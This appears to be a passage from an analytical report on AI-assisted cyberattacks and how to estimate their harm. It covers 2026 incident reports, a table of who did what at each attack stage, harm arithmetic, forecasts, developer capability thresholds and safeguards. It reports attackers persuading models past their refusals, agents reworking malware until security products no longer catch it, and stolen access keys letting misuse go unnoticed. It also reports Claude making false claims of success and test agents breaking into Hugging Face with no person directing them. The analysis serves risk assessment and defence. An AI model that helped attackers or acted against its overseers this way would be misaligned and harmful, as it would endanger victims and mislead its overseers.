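Rudis may well have been right about the number of attackers in 2025, but lower labour costs can still greatly increase harm if they let a group attack more victims. The PaperCut campaign, which his company later investigated, is an example.

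Anthropic benefits if people believe Claude is powerful, and it argues in the same report that defenders need Claude because of that power. But it gains little from admitting that Claude invented results or that most of the attacks failed, so those admissions deserve more trust than its claim of a "fundamental change".

### Five attackers in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers attackers whom the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists the five main hacking cases.

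| Attacker | Organisations targeted | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 | Email taken from at least 8 |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective | Not given | Data from about 200 customers of one software provider, among others |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 | Data or access at 3 |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in one campaign | Never reached the unreleased Claude model it wanted |
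| French-speaking activist working alone | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 |

The activist got into at least a third of the targets, more than the 2025 group did. The difference may be due to easier targets rather than better AI, since political parties and small media outlets are probably easier to break into than large technology companies. Anthropic also says these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found, so their average success rate would be a poor guide to attackers in general.

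Several of the attacks were fast. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

The Russian group used AI for stealth as well as speed. Its agents tested its malicious programs against security products and altered any that were detected until they no longer were. Heelan expects AI to be most useful to attackers on tasks like this, which an agent can do offline and which have a clear test of success. Anthropic concludes that attackers could, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders write them. It doesn't say how long the altered programs stayed undetected on victims' machines.

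Anthropic reports that people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, making money and reviewing results. It also warns against confusing autonomy with harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. A model's score for working alone is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is when a skilled criminal uses it.

Anthropic says that a year earlier, such campaigns would have required many skilled operators. This is an expert judgement about uplift, not a measurement. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarises the cyber cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". This is mostly right because the attackers relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. But the Chinese-speaking group also found several zero-days (previously unknown vulnerabilities) in a security product, and the activist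 used one in WordPress to get into at least four websites. If AI makes zero-days available to a lone activist, it can enable new attackers as well as make attacks cheaper.

Outside evidence supports part of one case. The Russian group took over hotel guest Wi-Fi to reach particular travellers, and Anthropic notes that Microsoft had described the same method in July. This makes it more likely that the attacks happened as reported, but it doesn't confirm how much of the work AI did.

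The activist ran the campaign for a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. An attacker using stolen keys looks like a paying customer to Anthropic at first. Anthropic eventually noticed this one, but it can't know how many others it has missed.

### Google's exploit_agent

On 16 November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) disclosed exploit_agent, a system of AI agents for turning patches into exploits. According to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, the server where Google found it also held stolen data and programs for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords, and planting back doors or removing those of rival attackers. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in Russian suggest a Russian-speaking developer or operator.

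| What Google observed | What Google did not establish |
|---|---|
| A system that can go from patch to attack without a person | That every exploit it wrote worked |
| Stolen data on the same server | That the system's exploits led to the theft |
| Signs of interest in French websites | How many organisations it affected |
| Comments in Russian | Who ran it |

The second row matters most. The operator could have stolen the data by guessing passwords, without any help from the exploit-writing agents. Yet in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee called it the first case her team had identified in which language models automated the whole process up to gaining "unauthorised access to organisations". In the same article, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, describes a system set up to go from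 a published fix to an "attempted break-in", a description that fits the published evidence better.

Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the finding alongside the company's own AI defence product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks in the next three to six months. The first title and this forecast can both be right only if "autonomous" means different things, perhaps finding and using an exploit in the title and carrying out a whole attack in the forecast.

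Google says that attackers who use agent systems currently give up stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces. Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) adds that many AI-written exploits don't work, and that security researchers spend time finding out which ones do.

Two of Google's earlier findings show why the details of an attack matter. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes a May case in which the exploit could get past a second proof of identity, but the criminals' own errors probably interfered with its use. CyberInsider describes an attacker who used AI agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in under six hours. The attacker started from cloud systems they had already broken into, so the six hours don't include gaining first access.

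### What attackers asked for

AI programming tools store a log of the user's requests. Cisco Talos collected many such logs and related files that attackers had carelessly left behind, and published an analysis of them in August 2026. The logs often show what an attacker wanted, understood and got wrong, which is hard to tell from a victim's records.

Talos found that AI's usefulness depended heavily on the attacker's skill. One novice got a model to write a program for denial-of-service attacks and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but couldn't fix faults without the model, whose replies increasingly contained objections. Much more skilled operators built a system called Hephaestus, which ran unattended from reconnaissance to persistence and broke into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. This supports reporting trial results separately for novices and experts.

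The logs and files also record a good deal of failure:

- A French-speaking attacker had a list of 9,180 systems to attack. The files they collected came from 54 of them, or 0.6%, although they may not have tried the whole list.
- A Portuguese-speaking tester had an AI tool try about 1.9 million passwords on a website. None worked.
- A Chinese-speaking operator's AI assistant took more than 4,200 actions and found a way to watch recordings from private surveillance cameras. It then failed to take over a server because its exploit relied on wrong guesses about the server's memory, an obstacle similar to the one that stopped most of the public PHP exploits.

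In another case, the attacker used AI, but it may not have contributed to the attack. A Turkish-speaking attacker secretly mined cryptocurrency on as many as 582 machines at once and used AI throughout their own servers. Talos found no conversation that linked AI to the mining software. If evaluators counted this as an AI-enabled attack, they would have to count any attack by someone who has an AI tool, even if the tool played no part in it.

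Talos also concludes that safeguards gave little protection, because most attackers persuaded the models to comply. Its sample probably makes safeguards look weaker than they are, since someone who gives up after the first refusal is less likely to build an attack tool that investigators notice.

### Who did what at each stage

The table compares four of Anthropic's cases with exploit_agent. "AI" means AI carried out most of the step, even if a person approved it, and "both" means a person worked through it with AI.

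| Stage | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Russian spies, 2026 | ShinyHunters affiliates | Lone activist | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | People | People | People | People | Not known |
| Preparing exploits or tools | AI | AI | AI | Both | AI |
| First access | AI | Both | Not known | AI | AI, success not shown |
| Exploring and moving inside | AI | Both | AI | AI | Not known |
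| Keeping access | AI | AI | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Copying and sorting data | AI | AI | AI | AI | Not known |
| Using or selling the data | Not known | Not known | People | Both | Not known |

Some of the "people" entries are based on Anthropic's general statement about what humans still did, not on details of the particular case. People don't always choose the targets. The agent in Unit 42's case chose its own, but it didn't get into any of them.

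The last row has the least evidence of AI doing the work alone. This may be because attackers make decisions about money themselves, or because they make those decisions where an AI developer can't see them. Which explanation is right affects any estimate of harm, because a tool that already helps with extortion out of the developer's sight would look harmless at that stage.

All the cases in the table involve a person who wanted to do harm. In July 2026, however, AI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face with no human attacker directing them. Threat models built around human intent leave out such incidents.

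### Before or after first access

In Anthropic's larger dataset, AI use is concentrated in the stages before attackers first gain access. Guru and colleagues found that 69% of the 832 banned accounts had used AI to develop attack tools or other capabilities, but only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement. Privilege escalation, lateral movement, data theft over the network and destructive effects together made up 8.7% of all recorded actions.

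This doesn't mean that AI is bad at the later stages. Guru and colleagues don't say how many of the attackers got into a network, and those who didn't get in had no use for help with lateral movement. If only 108 of the 832 got in, then half of the attackers who could have used AI for lateral movement did so. Evaluators need this conditional rate, the share of attackers who used AI at a stage among those who reached it, just as they do when they combine test results from different stages.

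ATT&CK labels also don't show when AI helped an attacker, because they describe what a program does. About 56% of the accounts were labeled as using AI to collect data from a victim's machine, which happens after first access. But an attacker who asks AI to write a data-stealing program does so before that.

Attackers' use of AI may be shifting towards the later stages. In the second half of the study year, capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while searching a network for accounts rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%. The changes are small, and Anthropic's detection methods also improved during the year. The September report fits this trend, but it comes from the same company and covers cases chosen for being unusual. Verizon's figures on AI misuse, described earlier, also come from Anthropic's data, so the evidence for this shift comes mainly from one company.

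### Comparing attacks with test scores

To check a test score, an evaluator should look for attacks that match the threat model and start from the same point as the test. The table gives four comparisons.

| Test result | Reports of real attacks | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reported a login that had failed | Claude made similar false claims in the 2025 campaign | The test found a weakness that also affects attackers |
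| Claude Opus 4.6 never completed AISI's simulated company network | An attacker who used Claude took full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours | A zero for a model working alone doesn't rule out serious harm |
| AISI's ranges don't penalise alerts | Google says agent-driven attacks leave many traces | A score without defenders may depend on behaviour that would expose a real attacker |
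| Mythos Preview turned patches into exploits | Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos | Incident reports can't yet confirm or refute the score |

The second comparison is inexact because Anthropic doesn't say which version of Claude the attacker used, and because the attacker started with a stolen login token for a different kind of system. An evaluator could find out which difference mattered by giving Opus 4.6 a similar token in a copy of such a system and running it first alone and then with a person directing it.

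A match can be misleading too. Suppose a test predicts that attackers will get into 30% of their targets. The activist got into 14 out of 42, or 33%, which is close to the prediction. But the agreement could easily be a coincidence, because Anthropic selected the case for being notable, the 14 is a minimum, and the targets may have been much weaker than those in the test.

The most capable models are the hardest to check this way because fewer attackers have access to them and investigators may take months to publish their findings. When evaluators test a model, they can write down which stage they expect it to help with most and what failures they expect attackers to run into. They can then compare those predictions with incident reports published over the following year.

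## From stage results to an estimate of harm and a decision

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm the model would add. Evaluators can use test scores and incident reports to estimate how many attacks take place, how often they succeed and how much each success costs the victim. These estimates are usually rough, but they can show which stage limits attackers and so which safeguard would prevent the most harm.

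### Attempts × chance of success × loss

Suppose ransomware groups attack mid-sized firms in one country 200 times a year. They succeed 3% of the time, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm is

200 × 3% × $2 million = $12 million a year.

With an AI tool, the groups make 600 attempts and succeed 4% of the time:

600 × 4% × $2 million = $48 million a year.

The tool quadruples the harm, adding $36 million. Most of the increase comes from the number of attempts, which triples, while the success rate rises by only a third.

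The number of attempts depends on how many attackers there are and how many firms each can attack. The success rate is the product of the success rates at each stage, each conditional on success at the earlier stages. For example, attackers might get into 20% of the firms they target, finish before defenders contain them in 50% of those, and cause a loss in 40% of the cases where they finish, which gives a success rate of 4%. The loss should include recovery costs and lost business as well as ransoms.

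Now suppose the groups have enough negotiators and money launderers to collect ransoms from only 15 victims a year, when the 4% success rate would give them 24. If they leave the other nine firms alone, the harm falls to 15 × $2 million = $30 million and the uplift to $18 million. If they encrypt all 24 firms' servers before running out of time to negotiate, the harm is still $48 million, even though the groups earn no more than they would from 15.

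### Ranges instead of single numbers

An evaluator rarely knows any of these numbers well. Suppose the best guesses are 600 attempts, 4% and $2 million, and the evaluator is 90% sure that each true value lies between half and double the guess. A *Monte Carlo simulation* draws a random value for each number from its range, multiplies the three values, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how likely different amounts of harm are.

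If the three errors are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for harm is about $14 million to $159 million. The median is $48 million, but the average is $63 million because a few very bad outcomes pull it up. Multiplying the three lowest values together, and then the three highest, would give a range of $6 million to $384 million. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, since all three guesses would rarely be that far off in the same direction, but it is right if the errors have a common cause, such as an overestimate of the tool's skill that inflates all three numbers.

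Evaluators can often be more certain about the ratio than about the total. If victims lose the same amount with or without AI, an error in the $2 million changes both totals by the same proportion, and the harm still quadruples.

### When defenders and attackers adapt

Attackers and defenders both adapt within a year. In the next table, defenders notice the wave of attacks after three months and start patching faster, which halves the success rate. Three months later, the attackers switch to bought passwords and regain part of that loss.

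| Period | Attempts | Nobody adapts | Defenders adapt | Attackers adapt too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 150 | 6 victims (4%) | 6 victims (4%) | 6 victims (4%) |
| April–June | 150 | 6 victims (4%) | 3 victims (2%) | 3 victims (2%) |
| July–December | 300 | 12 victims (4%) | 6 victims (2%) | 9 victims (3%) |
| Harm over the year | | $48 million | $30 million | $36 million |

An estimate based only on the first quarter would be a third too high. An estimate that included the defenders' response but ignored the attackers' response would be a sixth too low.

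Defenders may also use the same AI model. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the British technology trade association, reports that a government project using advanced AI found hundreds of potential vulnerabilities in government code during its pilot. A developer estimating the net effect of a release should subtract the harm that such work prevents. But the benefits won't reach everyone equally, and a firm like the wholesaler, with a part-time contractor, may face AI-assisted attackers for years before it has AI-assisted defences.

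### SaferAI's cyber risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the research organisation SaferAI, is one of the first attempts to make such estimates systematically. It presents nine models, each for a different kind of attack, and rates attackers by operational capacity (OC), from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions). For example, one model covers OC3 attackers using ransomware, and another covers OC4 attackers disrupting infrastructure.

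Each model estimates yearly economic damage from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The team divided the chance of success into steps based on ATT&CK tactics. They first used threat reports and past cases to estimate every factor for attackers who use little or no AI, and an expert reviewed each model.

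To include the effect of AI, they linked the factors to scores on two benchmarks, CyBench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. In effect, the team asked experts how much more often attackers would succeed at a given step, and how many more people would try, if an AI model could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. An expert might answer that the chance of first access rises from 20% to 25%, and add a range to show how unsure they are.

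Nine cybersecurity experts answered such questions for one of the nine scenarios in a *Delphi study*, in which experts give estimates, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. Language models acting as experts supplied estimates for all the scenarios, and one human expert checked these for implausible values. The team then ran a separate Monte Carlo simulation for each expert and pooled the results, which preserves disagreements that averaging would hide. If one expert thinks AI will multiply attempts by 1.2 and another thinks by 10, averaging gives 5.6, which neither believes, while the pooled result includes both possibilities.

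The models gave these main results:

- In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of 2025 raised the total risk.
- If AI could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks, the risk would be significantly higher again.
- All four factors contributed to the increase, and none dominated across the scenarios.
- AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.
- Of the 14 tactics, AI helped most with Initial Access, Execution (running malicious code) and Impact, though the amount of help varied widely within each.

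SaferAI's experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chance of success. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The language models were more confident than the human experts. Their estimates were similar for probabilities but often much lower for quantities. In the ransomware example above, most of the uplift came from the number of attempts, which is the kind of factor the experts disagreed about most.

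### Does the mapping rest on judgement?

Nobody has observed how the number of criminals or the share of attacks that succeed changes with a model's CyBench score, so the experts had to guess. The simulation turns their guesses into a result that looks more scientific than it is. The agreement between human experts and language models on probabilities adds little support, since the models learned from much the same literature that the experts read. No one has yet tested either group's estimates against later attacks.

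The SaferAI team replies that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree and refine the estimates together, which purely qualitative assessments don't allow. Current practice also depends on judgement. A developer that adds safeguards when a model reaches a certain score has implicitly decided how dangerous that score is, but hasn't measured how much risk the safeguards remove. The team notes that nuclear power and aviation moved from qualitative to quantitative risk assessment for similar reasons.

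This is a good reason to publish such estimates, but not to rely on them yet, and the team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The comparison with nuclear power also has limits. Engineers can count how often a type of valve fails, whereas attackers and defenders change their behaviour in response to each other.

A second problem is benchmark saturation, which has become more serious since 2025. Anthropic's Mythos has completed every task in CyBench, so the extreme case in SaferAI's models is now the current case for the factors linked to that benchmark. Updating these models would require harder benchmarks, preferably ones that also cover the stages after first access. When the only inputs are exploit-style challenges, the experts have to guess what a high score means for evasion or extortion.

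### The NCSC's forecasts

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) rates AI uplift in words instead of dollar amounts. Its January 2024 report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, forecast how much AI would help three types of attacker over the next two years. The ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states and organised crime | Less-skilled criminals and activists |
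|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, other deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

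The table treated each stage and each type of attacker separately, which much of the later work failed to do. It forecast that AI would help most with novices' attempts to deceive people and least with moving through a network, for attackers of any type.

The emphasis had changed by May 2025, when the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* predicted that the most important development would be AI help with finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. It also said that skilled attackers would probably use AI to automate evasion, but that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" by 2027. In British intelligence assessments, "unlikely" means a probability of about 25–35%, so a fully automated advanced attack before then wouldn't by itself show that the forecast was poor.

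The table compares some of these forecasts with the evidence available in November 2026.

| Forecast | Evidence | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: phishing and deception would gain most | AI emails did as well as experts' in a small trial, but phishing's share of breaches barely changed | Partly |
| 2024: little or no help with lateral movement | Claude tried stolen passwords on other systems in the 2025 espionage campaign | Probably too low |
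| 2024 and 2025: AI would improve existing methods, not create new ones | The NCSC saw no AI use in real attacks that enabled a new class of attack | Yes |
| 2025: attackers would exploit disclosed flaws even sooner | The median time fell, but the number exploited within a month was flat up to June 2026 | Unclear |
| 2025: fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 | AI agents attacked Hugging Face with no person directing them | In doubt |

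The evidence for the third row comes from the NCSC's annual review of November 2026, as reported in techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*. The NCSC was therefore judging its own forecast, and its standard was loose because "new class of attack" excludes familiar attacks by new kinds of attacker. The answer for the last row depends on whether the Hugging Face attack counts as "advanced", but the attack does weaken the NCSC's statement that skilled people would have to stay involved.

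The 2025 assessment also expected attacks to become more frequent and intense. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026. It gave support in 337 cases, down from 429 the year before, and rated 80 as nationally significant, down from 204. These figures don't show the predicted rise, at least for serious attacks in the UK, but they include only incidents the NCSC knew about, and a change in how it classifies them could explain part of the drop.

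In one of the newest forecasts, the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. This will be hard to use in a harm estimate, because ransomware that an AI helped to write might fulfil the forecast even if it did no more damage than ransomware written by people alone. The forecast would be more useful if the NCSC estimated how many attacks to expect, or how much longer they would keep a hospital from working.

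### Developers' thresholds

AI developers set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they promise extra tests or safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 report lists its members' thresholds for cyberattacks, though companies often revise the wording. Most describe either an AI model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or one that completes attacks with no human help.

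The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It lists cyber offence as one of the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, but leaves each developer to define measurable risk levels and say which it would accept.

| Framework | What it covers | Stages it mentions | Can exploit skill alone trigger it? |
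|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Whole attack, or exploits | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical | Making zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of whole attack on hardened targets | Whole attack, or exploits | Yes |
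| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Helping enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None | Only if it adds that much harm |
| Anthropic, cyber operations | Significantly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Exploits, malware, hard-to-detect intrusions | Apparently yes |
| EU code | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by lowering barriers for attackers | Finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, using them, scaling up | Depends on the developer's own levels |

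"Hardened" targets have strong, up-to-date protections. The answer for Anthropic is "apparently" because it gives the discovery of new zero-day exploit chains as an example of the ability in question. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic also listed this ability as one to investigate further, without settling which safeguards it would require.

Google DeepMind's threshold is closest to what matters because it refers to expected harm. A model could cross it by greatly improving extortion, but not by writing excellent exploits if attackers still failed at later stages. The threshold is also the hardest to check, because Google DeepMind would need an estimate like the one at the start of this section, and the threshold doesn't specify how many dollars or victims make the harm "severe". OpenAI's exploit condition is easier to test, but a model could be very useful for sorting stolen files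 or negotiating ransoms without meeting it.

There is a good case for letting exploit skill trigger safeguards anyway. A state unit that already has the people for every other stage could use a new exploit immediately, and a developer that waited for proof of harm would act too late. The exploit condition makes most sense for highly skilled, well-funded attackers like these, since novices often fail at later stages even with a working exploit. But Frontier Model Forum notes that the frameworks mostly focus on unskilled attackers and generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-funded ones.

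### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached it. A model reaches Critical by meeting either of two conditions, and the published evidence is mostly about the first, the ability to make zero-day exploits without human help.

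Some of that evidence came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated because the model had probably learned about old vulnerabilities in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On this test, Astra took control far more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that nobody had reported.

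OpenAI's own experts also gave Astra widely used, hardened software and told it to find a way in. They could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but they could not offer ideas or steer its research.

| Target | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, a version without some of its usual protections | Ran commands on the computer outside the browser's protective barrier | 29 hours |
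| Browser, the official release | Same, after adapting the exploit | 12 more hours |
| Core of an operating system | Went from an ordinary user's rights to full control | Within 12 hours |

These results are stronger evidence than the benchmark scores, because Astra couldn't have memorised flaws that nobody knew about. But the condition refers to exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems, and these tests covered one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to judge whether that was enough to meet it.

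The outside tests gave mixed results. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, phones and databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges and didn't get into any fully hardened target. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI, which may have used different targets, a larger computing budget or a looser definition of "hardened". Neither company has published enough detail for outsiders to tell.

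There is less evidence for the second condition. In Irregular's ten simulated multi-stage attacks, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but Irregular doesn't describe these as new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The evasion score rose only from 51% to 52%.

The Critical rating is therefore good evidence that Astra could give an attacker the exploits they need. It is weaker evidence about how much harm would follow, because that depends on whether obtaining exploits was the stage limiting the attacker.

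### Choosing safeguards by the limiting stage

The ransomware example shows why the limiting stage should guide the choice of safeguards. The table compares several safeguards, using the 600 attempts and the stage rates given earlier. The last column assumes that the criminals can cash out at most 15 victims and leave the others alone.

| Safeguard | Harm with no limit on victims | Harm if criminals can handle 15 |
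|---|---|---|
| None | $48 million | $30 million |
| Model refusals prevent a quarter of attempts | $36 million | $30 million |
| Faster patching cuts first access from 20% to 15% | $36 million | $30 million |
| Refusals and patching together | $27 million | $27 million |
| Faster containment halves the share of attacks that finish | $24 million | $24 million |
| Better backups cut the loss per victim by 40% | $28.8 million | $18 million |

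If the criminals already have more victims than they can handle, refusals alone do not reduce the harm, because they lower the number of available victims from 24 to 18 and the criminals can handle only 15. Faster patching alone fails for the same reason, although the two together lower the number enough to help a little. Backups help much more because they reduce the loss at every firm the criminals choose. An evaluator who ignored the limit of 15 would overrate refusals and patching.

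**Refusals** work best when an attacker needs the model for something recognisable, such as an exploit for a named product. OpenAI reports that, on its set of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why developers should report how often attackers succeed over many tries. Refusals also do nothing about models that attackers run on their own computers.

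**Account monitoring** makes those repeated tries risky for the attacker, because each one gives the developer another chance to notice. It also suits later stages, where single requests look harmless. Summarising a folder of contracts is ordinary office work, but doing it for 30 unrelated companies in a week is suspicious. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and gives its monitoring systems more context on those accounts than a single conversation. It also limits the model's most advanced cyber abilities to approved users, starting with a small group of testers. This restriction protects against strangers with new accounts, but less well against someone who steals an approved user's access key.

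**Patching** is the natural defence where attackers rely on n-days. The NCSC advises organisations of every size to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave", according to Computer Weekly. After the PHP flaws became public, the NCSC sent 110,000 warnings to British organisations. But the owners of some old industrial equipment can't patch it. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports the NCSC's view that attackers will probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in such equipment on a large scale. Operators who can't patch should spend more on separating that equipment from the rest of the network.

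**Faster containment** helps however the attacker got in, so it is a good choice when nobody knows which route AI will improve next. It is expensive, though, because someone has to be available at night. The wholesaler would probably do better to pay for automatic blocking, an offline backup and two-factor authentication than for its own security team.

In the NCSC's review, 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four routes: attacks on internet-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote-access services. A defender can use this figure to decide which routes to check, but not how to divide the budget between them. If a firm already requires physical security keys, spending more on password security will achieve little, even if stolen passwords are a common way into other firms.

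### Making the decision

A rough estimate can be enough for a decision. Suppose a developer could restrict an AI tool in a way that halves the $63 million average harm from the Monte Carlo example, but costs legitimate users $20 million in lost benefits, including the prevention of attacks that defenders would have stopped with the tool. The restriction is worthwhile because it saves about $31 million on average, which is more than the $20 million it costs. There is still a 40% chance that the true harm is below $40 million, in which case the restriction costs more than it saves.

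Now suppose half of the attackers the restriction would have stopped can switch to an openly available model that is just as good. The restriction then prevents only a quarter of the harm, or about $16 million, and is no longer worth its cost. The developer should therefore find out how well attackers could do with the alternatives before spending months on a more precise estimate of the loss per victim.
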